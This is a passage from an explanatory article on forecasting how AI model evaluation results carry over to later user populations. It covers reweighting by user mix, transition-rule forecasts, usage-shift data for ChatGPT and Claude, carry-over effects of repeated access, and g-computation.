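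Odds ratios, which many statistical programs report for success-or-failure outcomes, are worse still, because the odds ratio for a whole population may not be any weighted average of the odds ratios for its groups. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and an odds ratio compares the odds under two conditions. Colnet and colleagues describe an invented drug trial in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 both for women and for everyone else, but 0.26 for all the patients together.

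An evaluator who has each group's success rate under both conditions doesn't have to choose a scale for the effect in advance. They can use Proposition 1 to forecast the overall success rate under each condition, then calculate any measure of the effect from those two rates. But they must account for every characteristic that predicts success and has changed in frequency.

### Earlier versions of the formula

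Demographers have long used the same arithmetic, which they call standardization, to compare death rates between places with different age structures. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, trace the method back about a century and ask what justifies using it for causal effects. In their example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. They take the Los Angeles results for each age group and weight them by New York's age distribution. Replacing the two cities with two dates, and age with experience, gives Proposition 1.

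Pearl and Bareinboim represent the assumptions in a selection diagram, which shows causes and effects and uses squares to mark where two populations may differ. A diagram of the seats example has three variables: access to the model, experience and success. Access and experience each have an arrow to success. A square labelled "date" has a single arrow, to experience, because only the occupants' experience changes between January and September. Leaving out an arrow from the square to success represents the transportability assumption that the date affects success only through experience.

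A reader can check the formula against the diagram by removing any arrows that point to access, because the trial randomized it, and then looking for routes from the square to success. The formula is valid if holding the measured characteristics fixed blocks every route. Here the only route runs through experience, so recording experience is enough. An arrow from the date to access would not invalidate the formula, even if more people choose to use the model in September, because access in the trial did not depend on people's choices. An arrow from the date directly to success would invalidate it, since no measured characteristic lies on that route. The characteristics must also describe people as they were before they got access. If the firm measured experience at the end of the trial, using the model might already have turned some newcomers into experienced users.

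Pearl and Bareinboim also explain why the same data can require different formulas. In a second version of the example, the researchers do not know people's ages but do know their language skills, which vary with age and have no effect of their own. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, the researchers may need to reweight. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. Data on skills alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

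AI evaluators face this problem whenever they use account age as a stand-in for experience, so they have to find out why the share of new accounts changed. Suppose the firm classed anyone with a new account as a newcomer, and new accounts rose from 20% to 65% of seats. The forecast of 29.5 points would be reasonable if the firm had hired many beginners. But if it had moved its existing staff to a new login system, their skills would be the same and the right answer would still be 16 points.

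Other researchers reweight individual participants. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the trial. For September, each newcomer in the January trial counts as 3.25 people (65 / 20) and each experienced user as about 0.44 (35 / 80). With only two groups, this is the same calculation in another form. When there are many characteristics, some combinations will have few or no participants, so researchers usually derive the weights from a statistical model. The model uses a person's characteristics to estimate how likely they are to belong to the target population rather than the trial.

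Either way, the forecast is less precise than the original result. If 100 people had the model in January, 20 of them were newcomers, and the results from those 20 now get 65% of the weight. The September forecast is about as precise as a trial that gave the model to 44 people with September's mix of users. A firm that expects many newcomers should therefore make them a larger share of the trial than they are of its current seats.

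Degtiar and Rose distinguish generalizing a result, when the study population is part of the target population, from transporting it, when at least some of the study population lies outside the target. Reusing an AI evaluation will often mean transporting its result. They also list four ways in which a study can differ from its target: the people, the setting, the treatment and how researchers measure outcomes. Most of the methods they review correct only for differences between people and assume that the other three are the same. Proposition 1 has the same limitation unless the evaluator can measure what has changed in the setting and include it in X.

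The formula also needs each group's share at the future date, which the evaluator has to predict.

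## Predicting the later user mix

The forecast of 29.5 points for September depends on newcomers holding 65% of the seats by then, which nobody can observe in January. An evaluator can assume a value for that share, which gives the result to expect if the assumption holds, or forecast the share from the firm's records, which gives a prediction of the September result.

### Scenarios and forecasts

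The evaluator builds a scenario by picking a user mix and applying the formula to it. In the seats example, the model adds 10 points for experienced users and 40 for newcomers, so the uplift is 10 + 30p points when newcomers hold a fraction p of the seats. A newcomer share of 35% gives 20.5 points, and a share of 80% gives 34. Both results hold whatever happens in September, because each assumes a newcomer share rather than predicting it.

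For this reason, Forastiere and colleagues describe such a result as the effect of both introducing the intervention and setting the circumstances in which people will use it, rather than as a forecast. A manager who tells the board to expect 34 points is assuming that the firm will fill 80% of its seats with newcomers.

That can be reasonable if the firm controls its hiring. Scenarios also help when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the firm has agreed to run a new trial if uplift is likely to exceed 25 points. Uplift reaches 25 points when newcomers hold half the seats. The evaluator therefore only has to judge whether the newcomers' share will pass 50%, which is easier than predicting the exact share.

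To forecast the uplift, the evaluator uses past records to estimate how the user mix changes from one period to the next, then assumes it will keep changing in the same way.

### A fixed rule for a changing mix

Suppose the firm's records show that a seat held by a newcomer in one quarter has a 0.9 probability of being held by a newcomer in the next. Otherwise, the occupant has become experienced or an experienced person has taken over. A seat held by an experienced user has a 0.4 probability of passing to a newcomer. Newcomers hold 20% of the seats in the first quarter, so they hold 0.9 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 50% in the second. Repeating the calculation with the same two probabilities gives their share in later quarters.

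| Quarter | Newcomers' share of seats | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| First (January trial) | 20% | 16 points |
| Second | 50% | 25 points |
| Third (includes September) | 65% | 29.5 points |
| Fourth | 72.5% | 31.75 points |

The mix changes every quarter, but the rule behind it does not. Forastiere and colleagues state this as Assumption 3, the temporal transportability of time-varying modifiers:

$$X_i \perp A_i \mid \mathcal{H}_i$$

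As before, $X_i$ describes the seat's occupant and $A_i$ is the date, which can now be any period from the start of the records to the forecast date. $\mathcal{H}_i$ is the seat's history, meaning its earlier occupants' characteristics, whether it had the model, and fixed characteristics such as its department. We assume that once we know a seat's history, the date doesn't help us predict who will occupy it next. This assumption fails if anything changes the way the mix evolves, such as a hiring freeze or a training programme that turns newcomers into experienced users faster.

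Assumption 3 is about who the users are, whereas Assumption 2 required newcomers in September to do as well as newcomers in January. Either can fail without the other. For example, after a hiring freeze, the forecast mix would be wrong even if every newcomer performed as expected.

Proposition 2 applies the rule step by step. If only the previous quarter matters, and we leave out fixed characteristics and past access, it amounts to

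$$f_{T+F}(x)=\sum_{v_T,\ldots,v_{T+F-1}} f_T(v_T)\,p(v_{T+1}\mid v_T)\cdots p(x\mid v_{T+F-1})$$

Here $f_T$ is the last observed mix, p is the probability of moving from one state to the next, and each v is a possible occupant along the way. The formula adds up the probabilities of every path that ends in x. Four paths lead to a newcomer in the third quarter:

- Newcomer, newcomer, newcomer: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162
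- Newcomer, experienced, newcomer: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.008
- Experienced, newcomer, newcomer: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288
- Experienced, experienced, newcomer: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.192

They add up to 0.65. The paper's version starts from the first date in the records, but a firm that knows its latest mix can start from that mix instead.

The evaluator's assumption also includes how much history matters. Suppose newcomers never become experienced in their first quarter in a seat, but do so with probability 0.2 in each later quarter. If first-quarter and later-quarter newcomers were equally common in the old records, the average probability of remaining a newcomer would still be 0.9. But after a wave of hiring, most newcomers are in their first quarter, so more of them remain newcomers. The share in the third quarter would then be 66.4% instead of 65%.

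History includes past access because using the model in January may make people experienced by September. The seats example assumes this doesn't happen. To check that assumption, the firm would need records of what happens to newcomers after a quarter with the model.

### Estimating and simulating the rule

The forecast takes a few lines of arithmetic when there is one characteristic and two groups. With many characteristics, there are too many paths to add up, so Forastiere and colleagues suggest simulating them. The evaluator first fits a statistical model of how the characteristics change over time and uses it to generate a possible future for each seat. The evaluator then gives each simulated occupant the average outcomes of similar people in the trial, with and without the AI model, and averages the difference between the two outcomes over all seats.

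For a firm with 100 seats, a simulation would start with 20 newcomers and 80 experienced users, use the two probabilities to draw each seat's next occupant twice in a row, and then calculate the uplift. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the results could vary by chance alone. In about 95% of runs, newcomers would hold between 56 and 74 seats, and uplift would be between about 27 and 32 points.

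That range is too narrow because it treats the two probabilities and the trial's success rates as known exactly. If experienced users' seats pass to newcomers with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4, the third-quarter share is 55.2% and uplift is about 26.6 points. A mistake about the starting mix matters less in this example because the resulting error halves every quarter. If newcomers had held 30% of the seats in January, the forecast would be 5 percentage points too low for the second quarter but only 2.5 too low for the third. An error in the probabilities makes the predicted mix permanently wrong here.

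Evaluators can best estimate the rule by following individual seats, because several rules can fit the same overall shares. Newcomers' share would also rise from 20% to 50% if every seat had an even chance of going to a newcomer next, whoever held it. Under that rule the share would stay at 50%, and the third-quarter uplift would be 25 points instead of 29.5. An evaluator who has only overall shares would need the third quarter's to tell the two rules apart, and the fourth's for a first test of whether the rule was stable.

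### When the old result carries over unchanged

If newcomers had already held 80% of the seats in January, the same rule would give 0.9 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 80% in every later quarter. Each quarter, 8% of all seats would still go from newcomers to experienced users and another 8% would go the other way, so the mix and the 34-point uplift would stay the same.

Forastiere and colleagues call this case stationary. If the characteristics show no trend, past access does not affect them, and the future intervention covers the same units as the original one, then $\text{ATT}_F = \text{ATT}$. The old effect carries over without adjustment, provided that Assumption 2 also holds. The firm's rule in the example is stable, as Assumption 3 requires, whether the firm starts from 20% or 80%. But the user mix is stable only if the firm starts from 80%, so only then can it quote January's result in September.

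### Users whom no record covers

A forecast can use only transitions that appear in the records, a condition Forastiere and colleagues call recursive positivity. In the example, the firm must have seen what happens next to both newcomers' seats and experienced users' seats. If the evaluator thinks the last two quarters matter, the records must contain every two-quarter sequence that the forecast uses.

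The condition applies to individual seats, so the firm can forecast a newcomer share of 65% even if newcomers have never held that many seats. But this works only if turnover doesn't depend on the overall share of newcomers. A firm with many newcomers may have too few experienced colleagues to train them, so they would stay inexperienced for longer than newcomers did last year. The evaluator would then have to include the overall share in each seat's history, but the records would contain no example of a firm with 65% newcomers.

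A new kind of user is a more serious problem. Suppose that by September, 10% of the seats belong to automated pipelines, programs that send tasks to the model without a person involved. The January trial included none. The other 90% of seats keep the forecast split of 35% experienced users and 65% newcomers, so they contribute 0.9 × 29.5 = 26.55 points to the average. The pipelines' uplift could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so they contribute between −10 and +10. The firm therefore knows only that the overall uplift lies between about 16.6 and 36.6 points.

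Unlike the contractors in the earlier example, who were missing only from the trial, the pipelines are missing from the firm's whole history, so its records can't be used to estimate how many seats they will take over either. The 10% share is therefore itself a scenario. If the pipelines took over 5% of seats, the range would be about 23 to 33 points, and at 20% it would be about 4 to 44.

The firm can narrow the range by adding an assumption or collecting data. If it assumes that the model doesn't make pipelines less successful, the lower limit rises from 16.6 to 26.6 points. If a small trial then shows that the uplift for pipelines is at most 40 points, the upper limit falls to about 30.6. A larger trial of newcomers and experienced users would not help, because all the uncertainty comes from pipelines, which nobody has tested.

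### How ChatGPT's user mix has moved

Recorded user mixes have changed more slowly than the invented one, but the shifts are still large. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, because total use grew almost sixfold. A developer needs each use's share of messages to forecast a failure rate, and also the total number of messages to forecast the number of failures.

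Most of the shift came from people changing how they used ChatGPT. People who signed up later sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within each group of users who had joined at about the same time, and the earliest users' share stayed close to the overall figure. An evaluator who recorded only sign-up dates and forecast only new accounts would have missed most of the change.

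Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million sampled conversations. They excluded business, education and banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of sharing data for training, said they were under 18 or were not logged in. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but they make the figures a poor guide to the future share of malicious users, because some banned accounts will have belonged to malicious users.

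OpenAI now publishes usage data regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026 but includes only individual plans, so it probably understates business and technical use. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of requests in this data.

Joining the two sets of figures would be a mistake. Work use was 27% in June 2025 in the 2025 paper, so appending the new 32.2% would suggest that it had recovered. The figures differ even for the same month. In July 2024, writing made up 36% of messages in the paper but 34% in the newer data, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Southern (2026) also notes in *ChatGPT Data* that information-seeking rose less than in earlier data.

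Differences in sampling may explain some of this. According to its documentation, the first version of Signals sampled 100,000 messages a month from accounts with a declared age of at least 18. The 2025 paper excluded people who said they were under 18 but kept those who gave no age. OpenAI also adds random noise to the published figures to protect privacy. Work and writing both lose share within each source.

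Some parts of the mix have hardly changed. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, stayed at about 29% of messages throughout the 2025 paper's sample and made up 28.1% in the data Rijo describes. But requests involving images and other media jumped in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features. Their share then fell back and settled at just over 7%, compared with 2% a year before. A forecast based on the previous year's data would have missed the jump, and one that treated April's surge as a trend would have greatly overestimated image requests that summer.

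Some users' work has moved out of the chat data. Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% in the year to July 2025, which Chatterji and colleagues think may reflect programmers switching to other tools. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also says that Codex, its coding agent, is probably drawing technical work away from the chat product. The change can be very quick. OpenAI reports that Codex accounted for less than 10% of its average employee's tokens (the units of text a model processes) until August 2025, but has since become the main AI tool for work in every department, including Legal and Recruiting. An evaluator who saw only chat data might conclude that programming had become less important, when programmers had switched to a product that lets the model work more independently.

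### Claude's users and the length of use

The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations on Anthropic's consumer service in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. A test set covering any ten tasks would therefore have represented at most a fifth of February's use. Anthropic attributes part of the decline to programmers moving to its other products. However, almost all of February's tasks had appeared in at least one earlier sample, so the overlap condition nearly held for these task categories. An evaluator with results for every previously seen task could have reweighted those results to cover most of February's tasks.

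The February figures come from a single week and were affected by temporary events. Coursework fell by 5 percentage points in countries where schools were in session and by 12 where students were on holiday, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The site also reports that Anthropic's advertising around the Super Bowl brought in many first-time users during the same period. A rule estimated from November and February alone would predict the later user mix as if the effects of the school holiday and the advertising were permanent.

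Anthropic has since begun sampling every day. In its June 2026 report, personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, about twice the seven-point rise between November and February. On 14 April, the day before the American tax filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A forecast can include cycles like these, but estimating a yearly cycle requires more than one year of records.

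The mix of new and long-standing users is harder to use in a forecast. Anthropic found that users of at least six months' standing had a success rate 5 points higher than newer users, but the gap narrows to about 3 points within the same narrow task. If long-standing users fell from 60% to 30% of conversations, a 5-point gap would lower the average success rate by 1.5 points.

The 5-point gap partly reflects the different tasks that long-standing users bring. An evaluator who also forecasts the mix of tasks should use something closer to 3 points to avoid counting that difference twice. Both figures describe levels, so the evaluator can't use either to forecast uplift.

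Using the gap to predict how users will change over time is also risky, because today's new users may never come to resemble the early adopters who stayed.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes closer by following the same accounts over time. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is a running total, so it could not fall. The sample covered accounts created from mid-October 2025 and tracked their activity until the end of May 2026, so only accounts created before December could have six full months of data.

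These figures matter for the user mix even if nobody becomes more skilled. If half of all users are experienced and each sends 50% more messages than a newcomer, experienced users account for 60% of messages. An evaluator forecasting the failure rate per message should therefore weight the groups by number of messages, while one forecasting the share of users who see a failure should weight them by number of users.

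### A stable rule or a series of breaks

The gradual changes could come from a stable rule. The non-work share of ChatGPT use rose by 20 percentage points in the year to June 2025, and at that rate it would have reached 93% by June 2026. In the newer data, which run to September 2026, it is about 68%. Even allowing for differences between the sources, growth must have slowed sharply. That slowdown is not evidence that the rule has changed. In the seats example, newcomers' share rises by 30 points, then 15, then 7.5, while the two probabilities stay the same.

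Users' ages have also shifted fairly steadily, at speeds that vary by country. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in almost every country over the previous year, and that their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Assumption 3 allows for this variation because the rule can depend on fixed characteristics such as country. An evaluator could estimate a separate rule for each country, but could not apply France's rule to Singapore, where the share fell.

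Product launches look more like breaks in the trend. Image generation changed the mix within weeks, and coding agents moved a category of work elsewhere in less than a year. Even some of the gradual growth may depend on launches. Chatterji and colleagues think people used ChatGPT more over time partly because they slowly discovered uses for existing features and partly because the models improved. Discovery might follow a stable rule, but improvements depend on what the developer releases and when.

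The public figures aren't enough to determine how much of the movement is predictable, because they mostly give shares of messages at each date, while Assumption 3 concerns what the same user or seat does next. Finer categories only partly help. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. These data could show whether programming is shrinking in one country and growing in another, but not whether the same people have changed what they do.

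Developers have the account histories to test the rule properly. They could estimate it from records up to March, predict June's mix, and compare the prediction with what happened. They also know which launches they are planning. On the evidence so far, it seems reasonable to use recent records to forecast characteristics that change slowly a quarter or two ahead. A forecast for a year ahead, or across a major launch, also needs scenarios, including at least one in which people use the model in a way the original trial did not cover.

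The evaluator needs Assumption 3 only while the date is still in the future. In September, the firm can count its newcomers and put their true share into the formula without running a new trial. If they hold 58% of the seats instead of 65%, the estimate falls from 29.5 to 27.4 points. This correction still relies on Assumption 2, because counting newcomers doesn't show whether they perform as January's newcomers did.

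## Repeated use: when past access changes later users

The forecasts so far rest on the assumptions that access to the model lasts one month and that using it does not turn newcomers into experienced users. In practice, people keep access to a model for months or years. They get better at using it, come to rely on it or give it up, so the later mix of users depends partly on who had access earlier.

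### Effects that last or arrive late

*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) defines a carry-over effect as any effect of earlier treatment on the current outcome beyond the effect of current treatment. With an AI model, carry-over can come from past work, as when a programmer reuses code that the model wrote last month, or from a change in the user, as when a newcomer becomes experienced after a month of practice.

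Effects can also take time to appear. Forastiere and colleagues describe the timing with a delay B and a carry-over length K. The outcome in month t depends on access from month t − B − K through month t − B. If the model helps at once and last month's access still matters, B = 0 and K = 1. If new users spend their first month in training, B = 1, and a one-month trial would find no effect however useful the model was.

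Some evidence that past access changes users comes from emotional uses of AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who get emotional support from AI come to expect more of it, and later prefer it to support from other people. In the study it cites as its most direct evidence, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who had to discuss non-personal topics showed negligible change. So a record of who had access may be too crude if it omits what they used the model for.

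Carry-over can also differ between measures. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that 23.0% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people exposed, an AI that sought a relationship with the user produced about one more person with this pattern than an AI that avoided one. An evaluator who tracked only how much people liked the system would have missed the growing dependence.

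### Two months of access

Suppose the firm in the seats example hires a group of newcomers, all of whom stay for two months. With access to the model in month one, 60% of them are experienced by month two. Without it, 20% are. As before, experienced users succeed 70% of the time with the model and 60% without it, and newcomers succeed 60% and 20% of the time. If earlier access matters only by making people experienced, month two looks like this:

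| Access to the model | Experienced by month two | Success in month two |
|---|---|---|
| Both months | 60% | 66% |
| Month one only | 60% | 44% |
| Month two only | 20% | 62% |
| Neither month | 20% | 28% |

Two months of access therefore raise success in month two from 28% to 66%, an effect of 38 points.

To compare people with equal experience, an analyst might hold the month-two mix at 60% experienced and 40% newcomers in both groups. Success would then be 66% with the model and 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44% without it, an effect of 22 points. This comparison leaves out the 16 points that come from what people learned during their first month with the model. The 22 points instead measure how much success would fall if the firm took the model away from people who had already used it for a month.

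Earlier access has already changed users' experience here, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why ordinary adjustment for experience then fails. The adjustment blocks part of the effect of earlier access, as in the example, and it can make the two groups less alike.

For example, suppose half the newcomers are quick learners, but nobody records which ones. With access to the model, all the quick learners and a fifth of the others become experienced by month two. Without access, two-fifths of the quick learners do and none of the others. The totals are still 60% and 20%. But quick learners make up five-sixths of the experienced people who had access and all of those who did not. They make up none of the remaining newcomers who had access and three-eighths of those who did not. At each level of experience, the group with access has a smaller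 share of quick learners. If quick learners are also better at the tasks, comparing people at the same level of experience will make the model look less useful than it is.

If the firm randomly assigns people to two months with or without the model, it can compare the groups' results in month two and leave experience out of the calculation.

### When experience decides who keeps access

That solution fails if access in month two depends on how well people did in month one. Users who get little from a model cancel their subscriptions, and managers move licences to people who use them well. Experience is then a time-dependent confounder. Earlier access affects it, and it affects both later access and later success.

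The same problem arises in medicine. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV treatment before 2016, when patients started antiretroviral drugs only after their count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, and both the drugs and the count affected the patient's health.

Suppose the firm has 1,000 newcomers and gives a random half of them the model in month one. In month two, team leaders give it to 80% of those who have become experienced and 50% of those who are still newcomers, whether or not they had it in month one. Of those who have the model in both months, 240 are experienced and 100 are newcomers. Of those who never have it, 20 are experienced and 200 are newcomers. The three methods below all use these data.

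| Method | With the model | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the two groups directly | 67.1% | 23.6% | 43.4 points |
| Adjust to the whole firm's month-two mix (40% experienced) | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Use the mix that each kind of month-one access produces | 66% | 28% | 38 points |

The direct comparison overstates the effect because team leaders favoured experienced people. Ordinary adjustment removes that bias but also removes part of the learning. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* describes the same dilemma, in which including a characteristic affected by earlier treatment biases the estimated effect of that treatment, and leaving it out biases the estimated effect of later treatment.

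The third method is g-computation applied one month at a time. For people with the same access z in both months, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_2(z,z)]=\sum_x \mathbb{E}\big[Y_2^{obs}\mid Z_1=z,\,X_2=x,\,Z_2=z\big]\;P(X_2=x\mid Z_1=z)$$

The subscripts are months. The first factor is the month-two success rate of people who had that access and reached experience level x. The second is the share of people with access z in month one who then reach level x. Ordinary adjustment replaces this second factor with P(X₂ = x), the share of the whole firm at that level, as if access had no influence on experience.

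The mistake can reverse the sign of an effect. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses a hypothetical cohort of 15,000 people with two periods of treatment. Treatment in both periods lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 18 percentage points. A direct comparison of treated and untreated people makes it appear to raise the risk by 12 points, because people at higher risk were more likely to get the second treatment. Ordinary adjustment gives an effect of about zero, while the step-by-step formula recovers the 18-point reduction.

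Technology companies have reason to use such methods on their own products. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (2025), a paper from Meta, combines the formula with machine learning to handle large online experiments in which a change that users see in one session still affects them in later ones.

### Sequential ignorability

The step-by-step formula needs an assumption about who gets access in each month. Sequential ignorability, Assumption 5 in the paper by Forastiere and colleagues, is in simplified notation

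$$Y_i(d)\perp Z_{i\ell}\mid \text{history of } i \text{ up to } \ell,\quad\text{for every month }\ell\text{ of the access period}$$

Here d is a pattern of access, such as having the model in both months. The history covers earlier access, characteristics and results, including the characteristics measured just before access in month ℓ. Among people with the same history, those who get the model in a given month must be just as likely to succeed as those who don't.

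The assumption holds in the example because month-one access was random and team leaders then looked only at experience. It would fail if team leaders also favoured people who seemed keen, and keen people did better anyway. Randomly assigning each person's whole schedule at the start makes the assumption hold, if people keep to their schedules.

According to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020), researchers need sequential ignorability, consistency and positivity to compare long-term plans, such as ten years on statins with ten years off them. For the two-month comparison, positivity means that some people at each level of experience must keep the model and others must go without. If every experienced user had kept the model, researchers could not tell from the records how experienced users would have done if they had never had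 it.

Evaluators also need to specify which patterns of access they are comparing. Forastiere and colleagues sort all patterns into two classes, D = 1 and D = 0, and their Assumption 4 requires every pattern within a class to give the same outcome. Suppose an evaluator sets D = 1 for access in both months and D = 0 for anything less. The D = 0 class then combines patterns with success rates of 62%, 44% and 28%, so its average depends on how many people had each pattern. Comparing two definite patterns, in this case access in both months and access in neither, is safer.

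### Forecasting a later period of access

To carry the two-month result to a later date, the evaluator needs longer versions of the two transportability assumptions. Assumption 6 is about outcomes:

$$Y_i(d)\perp A_i\mid\mathcal{H}_i(d)$$

As before, A is the date. $\mathcal{H}_i(d)$ is a history consistent with access pattern d, and it now includes characteristics and results during the access period as well as before it. If someone who starts as a newcomer, has the model for two months and is experienced by the second month has a 70% chance of success this year, someone with the same history must have a 70% chance next year.

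Assumption 7 is about how people change, and it has two parts:

$$X_i\perp A_i\mid\mathcal{H}_i^{X}\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_i\perp A_i\mid\mathcal{H}_i^{Y}$$

The first part means that characteristics depend on past access, characteristics and results in the same way at both dates. In the example, a month with the model must still turn 60% of newcomers into experienced users, and a month without it 20%. The second part applies the same idea to observed results, because a bad first month can change what a person does in the second month.

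Assumption 7 can fail while Assumption 6 holds. Suppose that by next year free tutorials make 40% of newcomers experienced within a month, even without the model. Success without the model rises to 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36%, and the effect of two months of access falls from 38 to 30 points, although performance at each level of experience stays the same.

Proposition 3 combines these assumptions into a forecast. In simplified notation, with fixed characteristics left out,

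$$\mathbb{E}[Y_t(d)]=\sum_r \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{obs}\mid D=d,\,R=r\big]\;f_{\text{future}}(r)$$

R is everything relevant that has happened by the time access begins. The first factor comes from the old trial, and the second is a forecast like those described in the previous section. Suppose that newcomers will hold 65% of the seats when next year's access begins, and that experienced people stay experienced. Two months later, success with the model will be 0.65 × 66 + 0.35 × 70 = 67.4%. Without the model, it will be 0.65 × 28 + 0.35 × 60 = 39.2%, so the effect is 28.2 percentage points.

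The trial's 66% and 28% already include whatever newcomers learned during those two months, with and without the model, so the evaluator did not have to predict how many people would be experienced in month two. As Forastiere and colleagues explain, changes during the access period are part of how the intervention produces its effect. The firm could make this forecast even if the trial had recorded experience only at the start, but it would still rely on Assumption 7, because the old averages are right only if people learn as they did before.

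The evaluator has to specify who has access between the last records and the start of the future period. Forastiere and colleagues would typically assume that nobody does. That assumption suits a lockdown that a government has lifted and may impose again, but it rarely suits an AI model, since most firms keep their subscriptions running. If the learning rates stay the same, 84% of the original newcomers would be experienced after two months with the model, compared with 36% after two months without it. An evaluator who wrongly assumed a gap in access would therefore start the forecast with too many newcomers.

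**Errors in the printed formula.** Proposition 3 as printed differs from the version above. Equation 18 sums over two sets of variables, R and an intermediate history called G, but the average outcome inside the sum depends only on G. The proof in the appendix includes both, so the omission of R is probably a slip. It matters because G stops one period before access begins, so an evaluator who followed the printed version could ignore whether people are newcomers on the day they get the model. The forecast of these histories in Equation 19 also lacks a factor for how common each observed past is, which the appendix supplies.

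More seriously, the conditions listed for Proposition 3 omit sequential ignorability, and the proof never uses it. Proposition 1 similarly omits ordinary ignorability, but adding the missing condition would not be enough to fix Proposition 3. Its formula averages the results of everyone who followed a given pattern of access. In the example with team leaders, sequential ignorability holds, but those averages are 67.1% and 23.6%, so the formula gives 43.4 points instead of 38.

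Equation 15, which Forastiere and colleagues give for estimating past effects, has the same fault. To estimate what would have happened without access, it takes the month-two mix from people who had the model in neither month, when it should use everyone who went without it in month one. Equation 24, in the appendix, avoids the problem by updating the mix one step at a time. An evaluator can use Proposition 3 safely with a trial that fixed everyone's schedule at the start. With ordinary usage logs, where people choose whether to continue, the evaluator needs equation 24.

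### Predictions for a department and for a known user

Forastiere and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of prediction. One uses only fixed characteristics, such as a seat's department, and averages over everything else, including the past the firm has already observed. The other starts from each seat's full record to date.

Suppose newcomers typically hold 65% of a department's seats. If the firm knows only the department, it would predict an effect of 28.2 points for every seat. If access starts at once and the records show who holds each seat, the firm would predict 38 points for a newcomer and 10 for an experienced user. If newcomers turn out to hold 58% of the seats just before access begins, the average of these individual predictions is 26.2 points rather than 28.2.

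The first kind suits a general question, such as what the model would do for departments of this type. A manager with ten licences to hand out this month should use the second kind, which also needs fewer assumptions when access is about to begin. If the firm already knows everyone's characteristics, it doesn't need Assumption 7 to estimate the effect of a single month. It does need the assumption for two months, because people will learn in between.

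### Trials that measure repeated exposure

Few trials provide the data that these formulas need. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with help from an algorithm. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or lasted after the help ended. The count is approximate because an AI tool first classified the trials and a single person corrected its work.

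Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating four effects, which the two-month example can illustrate.

| Effect in month two | Access patterns compared | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Both months and neither | 66 − 28 = 38 points |
| Immediate | Month two only and neither | 62 − 28 = 34 points |
| Habituation | Both months and month two only | 66 − 62 = 4 points |
| Skilling | Month one only and neither | 44 − 28 = 16 points |

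The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, which helps explain why it changes over time. In month one everybody was a newcomer, so the effect was 40 points. By month two it had fallen to 38, because the immediate effect dropped by 6 points and habituation added 4. The immediate effect dropped because some people had become experienced without the model and had less to gain from it.

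The signs of the effects can also suggest what to do. If a tool does harm at first but helps after practice, users may need training before they rely on it for real decisions. If it helps at first and less later, users may have begun to accept its advice uncritically, or to ignore it. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest also interviewing users. A negative skilling effect would mean that people had become worse at working alone. The effect is positive in the example only because of the assumption that practice with the model also helps people without it.

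Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some participants always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest either gain or lose it at different times. A five-period trial has ten such groups. Random assignment fixes each person's schedule in advance, so the results can also be used with Proposition 3, provided that the researchers record participants' initial characteristics.

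A simpler trial, in which each person either always or never has the tool, estimates the global effect with fewer participants but can't separate the other three. Another common design randomizes access to the tool for each decision, so the same person has help only some of the time. Participants then get less practice with the tool than if they always used it, and what they learn from it can affect their unassisted work.

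One of Wang and Baiocchi's formulas shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a tool gives correct advice on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and constant use eventually makes people 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. Following the advice instead of rejecting it raises the chance of a correct decision from 10% to 90%. A long trial that provided the tool for a random half of decisions would understate the global effect by 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 percentage points. METR's first trial with programmers also allowed or barred AI task by task, so carry-over could have biased its result, but nobody knows in which direction or by how much.

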